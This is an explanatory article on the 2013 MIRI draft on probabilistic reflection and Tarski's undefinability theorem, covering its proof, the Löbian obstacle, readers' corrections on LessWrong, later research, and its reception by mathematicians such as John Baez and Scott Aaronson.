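# How the 2013 draft on probabilistic reflection from MIRI's workshop was received

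## The draft and the result it announced

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, is a paper in mathematical logic about formal languages that contain sentences about themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, posted an early draft on 22 March 2013, and the authors later revised it several times. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent, reasonably powerful formal language can define truth for its own sentences. The draft showed that such a language can still have a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, and that statements using this symbol can be accurate to within any margin above zero. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, checked the mathematics in public, and mathematicians outside MIRI, including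 John Baez, discussed it.

### The workshop of November 2012

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. It studied what would happen once an AI could improve its own design, and how to build one whose goals would stay good for people, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which MIRI published, describes Yudkowsky as a research fellow at MIRI and the foremost researcher on the subject.

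The institute held a workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012, which it later named the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. In a post of 7 March 2013, MIRI (2013) listed four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano (then at UC Berkeley), and Herreshoff and Bárász (both from Google). These four are also the draft's authors.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which introduced the draft to LessWrong, describes how the week went. Christiano arrived with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to get probabilities that agree with what they imply about themselves. The group spent the week proving that successive versions either could not work or would be no use to a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed like it might work. Yudkowsky wrote that without the hope that a rational agent ought to manage this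 somehow, the outcome would have been "just another batch of impossibility results".

Yudkowsky was a participant, and he had an interest in telling the story because he hoped it would attract mathematicians. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a notice of a talk Christiano gave at Harvard that October, gives the same account of who had the idea but credits the development to a series of workshops, not a single week.

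### The liar and the Löbian obstacle

A formal language with enough arithmetic can refer to its own sentences, because each sentence φ has a code number, written 'φ'. For any property the language can express, there is a sentence that holds exactly when its own code has that property. This standard result is called the diagonal lemma.

Suppose the language had a predicate True such that True('φ') ⇔ φ for every sentence φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G, the liar sentence "this sentence is not true", with G ⇔ ¬True('G'). Together, the two equivalences give True('G') ⇔ ¬True('G'), a contradiction, so the language has no such predicate, which is Tarski's undefinability theorem.

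The draft's introduction, part of which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* reprinted, reviews the usual responses. The most popular is to define truth for one language in a richer metalanguage, whose own truth must then be defined in a still richer language. Another is to let sentences like the liar be neither true nor false. The introduction calls this unsatisfying because the language has no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. Many properties that would matter to a self-describing system are left undefined as a result.

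MIRI came to this subject through a question about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains Gödel's result that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Arithmetic can be strengthened with reflection principles, which are axioms that express, at least in part, that whatever it proves is true, but the new system cannot prove its own consistency either. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that if a system proves "if φ is provable here, then φ", it already proves φ. So a consistent system cannot prove in general that what it proves is true.

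An AI might act only when it can prove that the action serves its goals. To approve a successor built on the same principle, it would have to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. It can do that if the successor uses weaker mathematics than its own, but not if the two use the same, so the mathematics would get weaker with each generation. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Participants in the same November workshop also worked on it directly, substantially refining Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper on agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves.

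### Why exact self-knowledge fails

Christiano's approach was to assign probabilities to sentences that one can neither prove nor disprove. An assignment P gives each sentence φ a number P(φ) between 0 and 1. These numbers must be coherent, meaning they come from a probability distribution over models. A model is a structure in which every sentence is either true or false, and P(φ) is the total probability of the models where φ is true. Contradictions therefore get 0 and logical truths get 1. P(φ) also equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ), because ψ is either true or false in each model where φ is true.

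The next step is to add a symbol P to the language, so that its sentences can mention probabilities too. P('φ') is this symbol applied to the code of φ, and so far nothing ties it to the actual number P(φ). A coherent assignment could give φ probability 1 while giving probability 0 to the statement that P('φ') = 1. The *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide posted on LessWrong, uses this case to show why coherence alone is too weak a requirement.

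The obvious remedy is to demand exact self-knowledge. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

No coherent assignment can meet this demand. It fails for a sentence G that is true exactly when its own probability is less than 1 (G ⇔ P('G') < 1).

- If P(G) is less than 1, the demand gives probability 1 to the statement P('G') < 1. But that statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
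- If P(G) = 1, then P('G') < 1 also has probability 1, and the demand read from right to left makes P(G) less than 1.

Similar contradictions arise outside MIRI's setup. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) derived one using only the left-to-right direction, but with the endpoint included: whenever P(φ) is at least r, the statement that P('φ') is at least r has probability 1, and whenever P(φ) is below r, the statement that P('φ') is below r has probability 1. A sentence equivalent to "my probability is not at least 1/2" then cannot be assigned any probability. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) found that even a weak-looking axiom is inconsistent with their basic theory of self-applicable probability. The axiom says that if φ has probability 1, then the statement that φ has probability 1 also has probability 1.

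### The reflection principle and the main theorem

The draft keeps one direction of the demand and leaves the endpoints out. Its reflection principle is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational a and b.

For G, a value below 1 is still impossible, by the same argument as before. The value 1 no longer leads to a contradiction, because P(P('G') < 1) = 1 no longer implies P(G) < 1. The assignment is then slightly wrong about itself, since it gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is less than 1. But the error is smaller than any positive fraction. Since 1 lies strictly between 0.999 and 2, the principle also gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is above 0.999, and the same holds for 0.999999 or any other fraction below 1.

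The principle also implies an approximate converse. If P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were below a, the principle would require P('φ') < a to have probability 1, so the probability that P('φ') lies between a and b would be 0. The same argument rules out P(φ) > b.

A drawback of the result is that the probability must fall on nonstandard models, which contain extra elements infinitesimally close to the ordinary numbers. For G, the value of the symbol P('G') must be less than 1 but greater than every ordinary fraction below 1, and no ordinary number meets both conditions. A later post, *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, credits Benya Fallenstein with a theorem that every coherent assignment obeying the principle gives the standard models probability zero. The post traces this to countable additivity, the usual rule for adding up infinitely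 many probabilities. A measure that adds up only finitely many at a time can put all its probability on the standard models and still satisfy a version of the principle.

The main theorem is that the reflection principle can be satisfied. Let L be a language that can code its own sentences and name the rational numbers, and let T be any consistent theory in L, such as the standard axioms of set theory. Let L′ be L together with the symbol P. Then there is a coherent assignment over L′ that gives every sentence of T probability 1 and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence of L′. The theorem is meant to cover sentences that contain P, although a misprint in an early version of the draft restricted it to L.

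### "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%"

Yudkowsky explained the principle with a sentence W, defined so that W ⇔ P('W') < 0.3. Disbelieving W makes it true and believing it makes it false. W is true if someone assigns it a probability of 29 per cent and false if they assign it 30 per cent, so no degree of belief seems stable.

Under the reflection principle, P(W) must be 0.3, because any other value leads to a contradiction. If P(W) were above 0.3, the statement P('W') > 0.3 would have probability 1. That statement contradicts W, so P(W) would be 0. If P(W) were below 0.3, the statement P('W') < 0.3 would have probability 1, and since it is equivalent to W, P(W) would be 1.

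When W has probability 0.3, the principle places P('W') within every interval around 0.3 but doesn't determine which side of 0.3 it falls on. The statement "P('W') is below 0.3" is W itself, so its probability is 0.3, and "P('W') is 0.3 or more" has the remaining 0.7. Yudkowsky describes the reasoner as thinking there is about a 30 per cent chance that P('W') is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over. The reasoner is still certain that P('W') is above 0.2999.

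Sentences of this kind are less artificial than they look. Campbell-Moore adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she gets the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half.

### How the proof works

The proof never constructs the assignment. It shows that one must exist, in four steps.

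1. Collect all coherent assignments over L′ that give T probability 1. Each is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The set is not empty, since T is consistent and so has a model, and one can give 1 to whatever is true in that model and 0 to the rest. It is convex: a weighted average of two such assignments is another one. It is also closed, and because it sits inside the cube it is compact, by a theorem of Tychonoff's.

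2. For each assignment P in the set, write down its reflection axioms. These are all the statements a < P('φ') < b for which P(φ) really does lie between a and b. Then map P to the set of assignments that give every one of these axioms probability 1. This set is never empty, because one can take a suitable model of T and let the symbol P stand for the assignment itself. It is convex for the same reason as before.

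3. Check that the map has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of assignments Pₙ approaches P, a second sequence Qₙ approaches Q, and each Qₙ gives probability 1 to the reflection axioms of Pₙ. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on. From there Qₙ gives a < P('φ') < b probability 1, and in the limit so does Q.

4. Apply the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For a map of this kind on a compact convex set, some point belongs to its own image. That point is an assignment that gives probability 1 to its own reflection axioms, which is what the reflection principle requires.

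The third step depends on the intervals being open. If an interval included its endpoints and P(φ) equaled one of them, the numbers Pₙ(φ) could approach P(φ) from outside the interval and never enter it.

A graph for W alone shows the same thing, with the actual value of P(W) on the horizontal axis and the values that the map allows for W on the vertical axis. To the left of 0.3 the only allowed value is 1, to the right it is 0, and at 0.3 every value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph is a step with a vertical segment at 0.3, and the diagonal crosses that segment at height 0.3. If the principle had included endpoints, the only allowed value at 0.3 would be 0, so the vertical segment would disappear and the diagonal would not meet the graph anywhere.

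### What MIRI claimed, and the limits Yudkowsky gave

MIRI made the first public claims about the result in its post of 7 March, two weeks before the draft appeared, writing that the framework gave "(what seems to be) the first definition of truth" expressive enough for reflective reasoning. When the draft appeared, MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Yudkowsky wrote in his post of a possible fundamental triumph over that theorem, and in the same sentence called the work very preliminary.

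"Loophole" is fair if read narrowly, since Tarski's theorem stands and the draft avoids it by using probability in place of truth. "Definition of truth" is harder to defend, because the draft's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists without defining one or singling one out. Campbell-Moore gives a companion to Alice's case, in which a person can do a handstand exactly if they believe to degree one half or more that they can. The reflection principle allows either probability 1 or probability 0 for the sentence saying that they can.

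The announcements differ most on set theory. Unrestricted comprehension, the rule that every property determines a set, leads to contradiction in ordinary logic. On 7 March MIRI stated flatly that the new framework provided a probabilistic set theory based on this rule and strong enough for ordinary mathematics. In his post, Yudkowsky mentioned only "whispers" of such a theory, which were not in the draft and "could easily not work out at all". His description of what the group had at the time is more accurate.

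According to the post, the proof was nonconstructive, so nobody had a way to compute the probabilities, and the Löbian obstacle remained. Yudkowsky wrote that researchers would need a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it before they could call the obstacle solved. According to MIRI's March post, the application to Löb's theorem was also still unexplored.

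The draft has a further limit. An assignment P can satisfy the reflection principle in every case, but it cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it does. For the sentence G, P gives probability 1 to P('G') < 1. If P also gave probability 1 to the general principle, it would have to give probability 1 to the claim that "P('G') < 1" has probability 1. That quoted statement is just G, so P would be giving probability 1 both to P('G') = 1 and to P('G') < 1. A reasoner can therefore be accurate about itself without being able to rely on that accuracy in general, much like the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for proof. Participants at the next workshop, in April 2013, found an improved version of the principle, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

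There was no algorithm until three years later, when *Logical Induction* (2016) gave a computable procedure for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. It cites the draft as one way of making self-knowledge precise, and on sentences like W its probabilities converge to the threshold. Progress on the Löbian obstacle has taken longer. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but note that he did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Their paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

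## How LessWrong readers checked the mathematics

Yudkowsky's post, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, listed its comment section as the preferred place for feedback on the draft. The thread has 168 comments, the earliest dated 23 March 2013, a day after MIRI posted the draft. Christiano answered many of the technical comments and kept uploading corrected versions of the draft to the same address. This caused some confusion, and one reader found that their copy was missing a formula under discussion.

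### An implication that runs one way

Abram Demski, later a coauthor of *Understanding Trust*, was uneasy that the reflection principle runs in only one direction. He compared it with theories of truth that split Tarski's equivalence between a sentence A and "A is true" into two one-way steps. A theory that keeps only the step from A to "A is true" makes too many sentences true, sometimes both a sentence and its negation. The draft's principle looked like that step alone. Demski asked what prevented an assignment from satisfying the principle trivially, by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b.

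Christiano replied that coherence prevents P('φ') < 0.4 and P('φ') > 0.6 from both having probability 1, because they contradict each other. He then used contraposition to derive the approximate converse, which includes the endpoints.

A follow-up commenter tried to sharpen this into a converse with strict inequalities on both sides. The converse fails when P(φ) equals an endpoint, as it does for the sentence G defined by G ⇔ P('G') < 1. The commenters concluded that the system asserts slightly too many strict inequalities and slightly too few non-strict ones, but that these two errors together produce no contradiction.

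The user cousin_it agreed with Demski that the one-way implication was disappointing and wanted the paper to mention the converse. He also asked whether closed intervals, which include their endpoints, would allow a full equivalence. The authors had tried closed intervals without success, and Yudkowsky's sentence W rules them out.

Christiano posted an edited version, but he cared less about the missing direction than his critics did. He wrote that, as a programmer, he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. A reader replied that an error this size would be satisfying if someone showed that nothing better was possible.

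### The missing prime

A comment by a user called tickli exposed the most serious error in the text. Tickli wrote that the main theorem "might sneakily introduce a meta-language". As printed, the theorem guaranteed reflection only for sentences of L, the original language, which does not contain the symbol P.

That version is trivial, as tickli suspected. It can be proved by taking a single model of T, assigning probability 1 to the sentences of L that are true in it and 0 to those that are false, and interpreting the symbol P as giving these values. Every statement about the probability of a sentence of L is then correct. The printed theorem does not apply to liar-like sentences, because they contain P. This is Tarski's solution, in which a richer language describes a poorer one.

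Christiano agreed at once that the theorem as stated had a trivial solution. The statement should have said L′, the language extended with P, instead of L, and the proof already covered L′. Benya Fallenstein, who thought everyone else had missed the bug, explained why the corrected theorem has no such solution, using the example of a sentence G for which G ⇔ P('G') < 0.5.

- If P(G) = 0, reflection gives P('G') < 0.5 probability 1, so P(G) = 1.
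- If P(G) = 1, reflection gives P('G') > 0.5 probability 1, so P(G) = 0.

Some sentences therefore need probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Another reader went further and showed that no single model can have positive probability. The proof takes any sentence G with positive probability and a rational number p between one third and two thirds of P(G). By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H that is true exactly when G is true and P('G and H') < p. The reasoning that fixes P(W) at 0.3 also fixes P(G and H) at p, so H splits G into two parts, each with less than two thirds of G's probability. Only one of these parts can be true in a given model. Repeatedly splitting the part that is true in the model pushes the upper bound on the model's probability towards zero.

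Readers also made smaller corrections. They pointed out that Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces and supplied references for the infinite-dimensional version. Someone suggested a cleaner way to show that the map has a closed graph, and the authors adopted it.

One reader noticed that the theory T is written in the language L, so its axioms cannot mention the probability symbol P. This matters for set theory, which has an axiom for each property that can pick out a subset of a given set. The theorem as stated did not provide such axioms for properties that involve probability. The reader proposed letting T's axioms mention P as long as they are consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent assignment. The authors' side replied that this looked right but that there was no time to change the paper.

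Months later, a gap in the definition of coherence came up in the comments on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*. The draft also characterised coherence by three rules: logical truths have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). Readers could not derive from these rules that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ", and it does not in fact follow. An assignment can obey all three rules while using one probability distribution for sentences whose first part is φ and another for sentences whose first part is ψ. Adding a rule that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities closes the gap without changing the main theorem. Yuan (2016) lists this rule among the axioms of coherence in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*.

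### A false sentence with probability 1

Stuart Armstrong raised a deeper difficulty in the thread with the sentence G ⇔ −1 < P('G') < 1. This is the draft's own example with a lower bound added to match the form of the reflection principle. As in that example, P(G) has to be 1.

Armstrong then suggested that if we can prove P(G) = 1, the system might be able to prove P('G') = 1 too. That would contradict G, so the system would prove "not G" while assigning it probability 0.

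Christiano answered that we can prove P(G) = 1 but the system can't. Our proof uses the reflection principle as a general rule. The system lacks that rule and has only T and an infinite list of particular facts, such as 0.999 < P('G') < 1.001, one for each sentence and each pair of bounds that fits. None of these facts settles whether P('G') is exactly 1 or slightly less, so the list neither proves nor refutes G.

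Everything on the list can be true in two ways. Either P stands for the actual assignment, in which case P('G') is 1 and G is false, or P('G') is a nonstandard number infinitesimally below 1 and G is true. The assignment puts all its probability on models of the second kind, so it gives G probability 1 even though G is false on the intended reading of P, which is an error but not a contradiction.

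Armstrong also asked how anyone knew that the list itself was consistent. Its consistency follows from the main theorem, which gives T and the whole list together probability 1. An inconsistent theory has no models, so a coherent assignment must give it probability 0.

Another commenter suggested that in the true model of the world, P('φ') has a nonstandard value and P(φ) is its standard part, the one ordinary number infinitely close to it. The commenter imagined an agent that computes better and better approximations to its probabilities, with the symbol P referring to the whole sequence. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on always stays below 1 but has a limit of 1, which is how G can be true while P(G) is 1. The commenter called the idea "rather handwavy", and nobody in the thread made it precise.

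The infinitesimals also appear near zero. One example is a sentence G equivalent to "G has probability 0". Its probability must be 0, since any positive value would make the system assign probability 1 to G being false. The system therefore assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is not 0, and also to the statement that P('G') is below 1/n, for each ordinary whole number n.

Such an assignment violates a rule that many probability theorists adopt, logician Haim Gaifman's condition. The rule requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Here the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') exceeds 1/n for some n, but probability 0 to the statement that P('G') exceeds 1/n for any particular n.

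Imposing the condition has a serious drawback, however. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that any assignment that meets it and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1 must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment.

### Taking 5 instead of 10

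Gary Drescher asked whether an agent could safely use these probabilities to make decisions. He was thinking of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses by working out what would follow if its program produced a given choice.

In his example the agent chooses between A and B. Option B pays 5. Option A pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true, where G ⇔ P('G') < 0.1. Reflection fixes P(G) at 0.1, so A should be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent should take A.

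Drescher described an assignment that appears to meet every requirement and still leads the agent to take B. It gives "the agent chooses A" probability 0 and "the agent chooses B" probability 1, but the value of the symbol P for "the agent chooses A" can be a positive infinitesimal.

To evaluate A, the agent needs the probability of G given that it chooses A, which is the probability of "G and the agent chooses A" divided by the probability of "the agent chooses A". Both probabilities are infinitesimal, and the reflection principle places no limit on their ratio, which might be 0.6. A then looks worth only 4, so the agent takes the 5, as it was certain it would not choose A.

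Drescher concluded that a UDT agent would need some further criterion for picking its probabilities, and acknowledged that nobody had claimed otherwise. Another reader had met similar problems and thought that the obvious remedy, also requiring the reflection axioms to hold on the assumption that the agent chooses A, would fail. If A is the worse option, an accurate picture of the agent choosing it would have to include the fact that it is worse, but an agent of this design never chooses the worse option.

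The same reader suggested an agent that computes the expected payoff of each action without conditioning on its own choice. If all the players in a game do this, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano published a related approach to game theory in 2015, based on what they called reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an example very close to W. A program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, and prints the opposite of the answer. Neither fixed answer can be right, so the oracle has to flip a fair coin. Research on these oracles is still active, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*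 (2026) combines them with an idealised method of prediction.

### Believing the principle from inside

In April 2013, after MIRI's next workshop, Armstrong returned to Löb's theorem and asked whether it still holds when "provable" is weakened to "probable". Under the probabilistic version, a system that proves "if Q has probability at least r, then Q", for some r above zero, would also prove Q.

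The usual proof breaks down because it needs the system to recognise its own probabilities exactly, and each application of reflection loses a small margin. Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction, and suppose the system knows that the probabilities of F and "not F" add up to 1. It can then prove that F has a probability below 0.1. Since a false statement implies anything, it can also prove "if F has probability at least 0.1, then F". If the probabilistic theorem held, the system would then have to prove F.

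This was encouraging for work on the Löbian obstacle. In the discussion of Armstrong's argument, one participant replied that agents could now trust copies of themselves probabilistically, provided someone found an assignment that was both well defined and computable. The August 2014 post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* came from another attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, and from a wish to analyse sentences like "this sentence is probably true".

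Another obstacle turned out to be permanent. Christiano had told Armstrong that the general reflection principle has probability 0 when stated inside the language. A researcher working with Christiano and Fallenstein later proved that no coherent assignment can both obey the principle and give positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and obeys the principle.

Armstrong's sentence G is enough to show why. Let R be the statement, inside the language, that P is coherent, is certain of T and satisfies the principle for every sentence. If R is true, P('G') must be 1, by the same argument that showed P(G) = 1. So R implies that G is false. If R had probability 0.2, P(G) could be at most 0.8. Reflection would then make the system certain that P('G') is below 1, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if R has any probability above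 zero.

The researcher had hoped that a system could start with a little confidence in its own reflection principle and gain more by repeatedly conditioning on it, but the result ruled this out. An assignment can express belief in the principle, but only if it does not itself satisfy the principle. Commenters asked whether a principle with a fixed margin of error might avoid the problem. They were told that Christiano probably had a proof against this too, for small enough margins, but that nobody had written it up.

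### A computable successor

Another reader in the 2013 thread asked whether weakening the principle would make the assignment computable. The reply was that the difficulty came instead from requiring P to be certain of everything T proves. No program can assign a value above one half to every theorem of ordinary arithmetic and below one half to every refutable sentence.

Mercier and colleagues have since worked out how close a probability assignment can come to being computable if it gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. It can be limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses converging on the right value. It cannot be computable, and no program can even approach its values steadily from below or from above. Nobody can tell at any stage how far the current guess is from the limit, and Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computability practically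 useless for finite reasoners. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that limit-computable reflective oracles also exist for programs with any finite set of outputs.

*Logical Induction* (2016) avoided the barrier by giving up coherence at every finite stage. As Yuan explains, a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to everything that follows from its axioms, so it can't represent doubt about, say, the 10^100th digit of π. A logical inductor starts from a process that slowly lists theorems, and assigns probabilities to sentences before they appear on the list. At each stage, imaginary traders can bet at prices given by these probabilities, which must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

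Oscar Cunningham described the construction in a comment below Yuan's post. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one super-trader and looks for prices at which the super-trader would not bet. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler version of Kakutani's, provided each trader's strategy is continuous. For example, a trader may not switch abruptly from betting for a sentence to betting against it when its price passes 60 per cent, but must change its bets gradually across some small interval. Like leaving out the endpoints in the draft, this removes the sudden jump that makes a sentence like W paradoxical.

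A logical inductor's probabilities are computable and eventually become accurate about themselves. Someone in the 2013 thread asked whether this research could give a probability for P = NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. The draft's approach gives it a probability of 0 or 1 unless the axioms leave it undecided, and finding out which means settling the conjecture. A logical inductor can assign a probability in between while it lacks a proof, but it cannot direct its effort at a question that someone chooses.

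## John Baez and other mathematicians and logicians

John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, probably did more than anyone else outside MIRI to bring the draft to mathematicians' attention. He had written an online column, This Week's Finds in Mathematical Physics, since the early 1990s. In July 2010, in a post titled *Azimuth* on a group blog about mathematics and physics, he invited readers to his new blog of the same name (Baez 2010). The column later moved there. In an author's note, he describes "a big career shift" from fundamental physics and n-categories, a branch of abstract algebra, to technology and the global ecological crisis. He also kept up an interest in logic, and the note accompanies a dialogue in which he works towards a generalisation of Gödel's completeness theorem.

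By 24 March 2013, two days after MIRI posted the draft, Baez had written about it on Google+, Google's social network at the time. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, counted 26 reshares. Yudkowsky added a link to the Google+ discussion at the end of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, although he had asked for feedback on LessWrong. Around 31 March, Baez published a longer article on Azimuth.

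The LessWrong commenters who announced these two posts noted how long they were and how widely people shared them, but not whether Baez thought the result important or had checked the proof. The discussion under his first post was lost when Google closed Google+ to the public in 2019. The draft was only one of his interests that spring. *Diary* (Baez, 2013) is mainly about the Silk Road, where he was due to travel in August, and its entries for March and April don't mention the draft.

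The record from 2013 shows that Baez was interested, but his reshares shouldn't be read as endorsements. His interest does seem to have been real, since he returned to the subject at greater length within about a week and attended one of MIRI's workshops in December. His readers noticed as well, and *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014), a post on a blog about truth and engineering, took its subject from a meeting that Baez had reported.

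The evidence about Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, is weaker. It comes from Kaj Sotala, a regular LessWrong contributor, and no statement by Gowers has turned up. The wording in the thread was cautious even at the time: Baez and Gowers "seem to be taking an interest".

### Putting the draft into standard terms

One LessWrong commenter called the draft's notions of a coherent distribution and of closeness between distributions slightly idiosyncratic, and translated both into terms familiar to probability theorists.

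The translation starts from complete consistent theories, which prove or refute every sentence. These theories are the points of a space that logicians call a Stone space. A sentence φ corresponds to the region made up of all the theories that contain φ, and P(φ) is the size of that region. Because P is coherent, the sizes add up correctly when a region is cut into finitely many pieces.

Ordinary probability theory requires the same for infinitely many pieces, and the commenter pointed out that coherent assignments meet this requirement automatically. By a standard theorem, it is enough to check that whenever a sequence of shrinking regions has no point in common, their sizes go to zero. Suppose the regions belong to sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each implying the one before. If no complete theory contains all the sentences, they are jointly inconsistent. A proof of a contradiction uses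 only finitely many sentences, so some φₙ is contradictory by itself, and the regions from φₙ onwards are empty and have size zero.

The draft's idea of closeness is also familiar. Its assignments Pₙ approach P if Pₙ(φ) approaches P(φ) for every sentence φ. In a language with countably many sentences, this is the same as weak convergence, the usual notion of convergence for probability distributions. The main theorem is therefore a fixed-point theorem about ordinary probability distributions on an ordinary space. The map is new, and it sends each distribution to the ones that describe it correctly.

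Another LessWrong reader started a blog with notes on the draft and argued that the proof does not need the axiom of choice. This axiom of set theory allows infinitely many selections at once, with no rule for making them. The proof appears to need it because it uses Tychonoff's theorem to show that the infinite-dimensional cube is compact, and the general form of that theorem depends on the axiom.

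The reader was right, at least for a language whose sentences can be put in a numbered list, as those of arithmetic and set theory can. To prove compactness, it is then enough to show that any infinite sequence of assignments has a subsequence that converges on every sentence. Take the first sentence on the list and split the interval from 0 to 1 in half. At least one half contains the values given by infinitely many of the assignments. Keep the left half if it does, and otherwise the right, then split again. Repeating this picks out a subsequence whose values for the first sentence converge. Do the same for the second sentence within that subsequence, and so on down the list. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, a later term of the second, and so on gives a subsequence that converges on every sentence. Every selection follows a rule, so the proof needs no arbitrary choices.

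The proof's other infinite steps can be handled similarly. For example, one can extend T to a complete theory by going through the list and adding each sentence that is consistent with everything accepted so far.

This weakens the theorem's assumptions but does not help compute the probabilities. No program can decide in general whether a sentence is consistent with a theory, or whether infinitely many terms of a sequence fall in the left half of an interval.

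The same reader may have written *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, whose author first took notes on the draft a little over a year before August 2014. If so, at least one outsider remained interested in the draft well after the first week's excitement. That author also hosted a workshop in Seattle, where discussions led to the attempt at a probabilistic Löb's theorem.

### Talks at Harvard and MIT

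Christiano presented the draft to academic logicians at Logic at Harvard on 15 October 2013, in a talk titled "Probabilistic metamathematics and the definability of truth". MIRI put a video of the talk online. Two days later Yudkowsky spoke at MIT on "Recursion in Rational Agents: Foundations for Self-Modifying AI".

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, announced both talks on his blog in *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*. He was not neutral, since he had invited Yudkowsky and had written a paper on quantum money with Christiano, a former MIT undergraduate. But he had also debated Yudkowsky by video and described himself as "intensely skeptical" of many ideas popular on LessWrong.

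Aaronson told his readers that Christiano's talk would be related to Yudkowsky's but somewhat more technical. A commenter, Bill Kaminsky, posted a reading list for people who couldn't attend. He listed the 10 June 2013 version of the draft as the reading for Christiano's talk and the second part of Yudkowsky's.

Aaronson later added a long review, which covers only Yudkowsky's talk. He thought the talk was "basically excellent". More than 200 people came and stayed engaged, although the material was quite technical. Most of the talk concerned the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Yudkowsky's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code and search for proofs about what the other will do.

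One of these programs cooperates if and only if ordinary arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem shows that the program cooperates with an exact copy of itself, rather than the two waiting for each other forever. Let C be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. One can prove from the code that "if C is provable, then C", so by Löb's theorem C is provable. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates. Löb's theorem also prevents a consistent system from proving that everything it proves is true.

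The second part of the talk was about the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky went through several "hacks" for getting around it, but Aaronson gathered that Yudkowsky was satisfied with none of them and considered the problem open. The review doesn't mention probabilities, so its praise is weak evidence of how the audience would have judged the draft's theorem.

A reader asked whether Yudkowsky had addressed how long it would take one program to certify another. Aaronson replied that Yudkowsky hadn't really, but guessed he would say that if nobody knows how to do it even with unlimited time, that problem should come first. The same defence could be made of the draft's theorem, which doesn't deal with computation.

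Aaronson was struck that Yudkowsky never explained why he cared about these problems. Aaronson knew the reason from LessWrong, but would have liked to hear the connection to superhuman AI explained. The omission did not hurt the reception, and several of Aaronson's colleagues appreciated the results while "neither knowing nor caring about the ideology". Their reaction is probably the best evidence from the time that academics could take an interest in this kind of work for its own sake, although Aaronson's account covers the talk as a whole and he hosted it.

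### Logicians on self-referential probability

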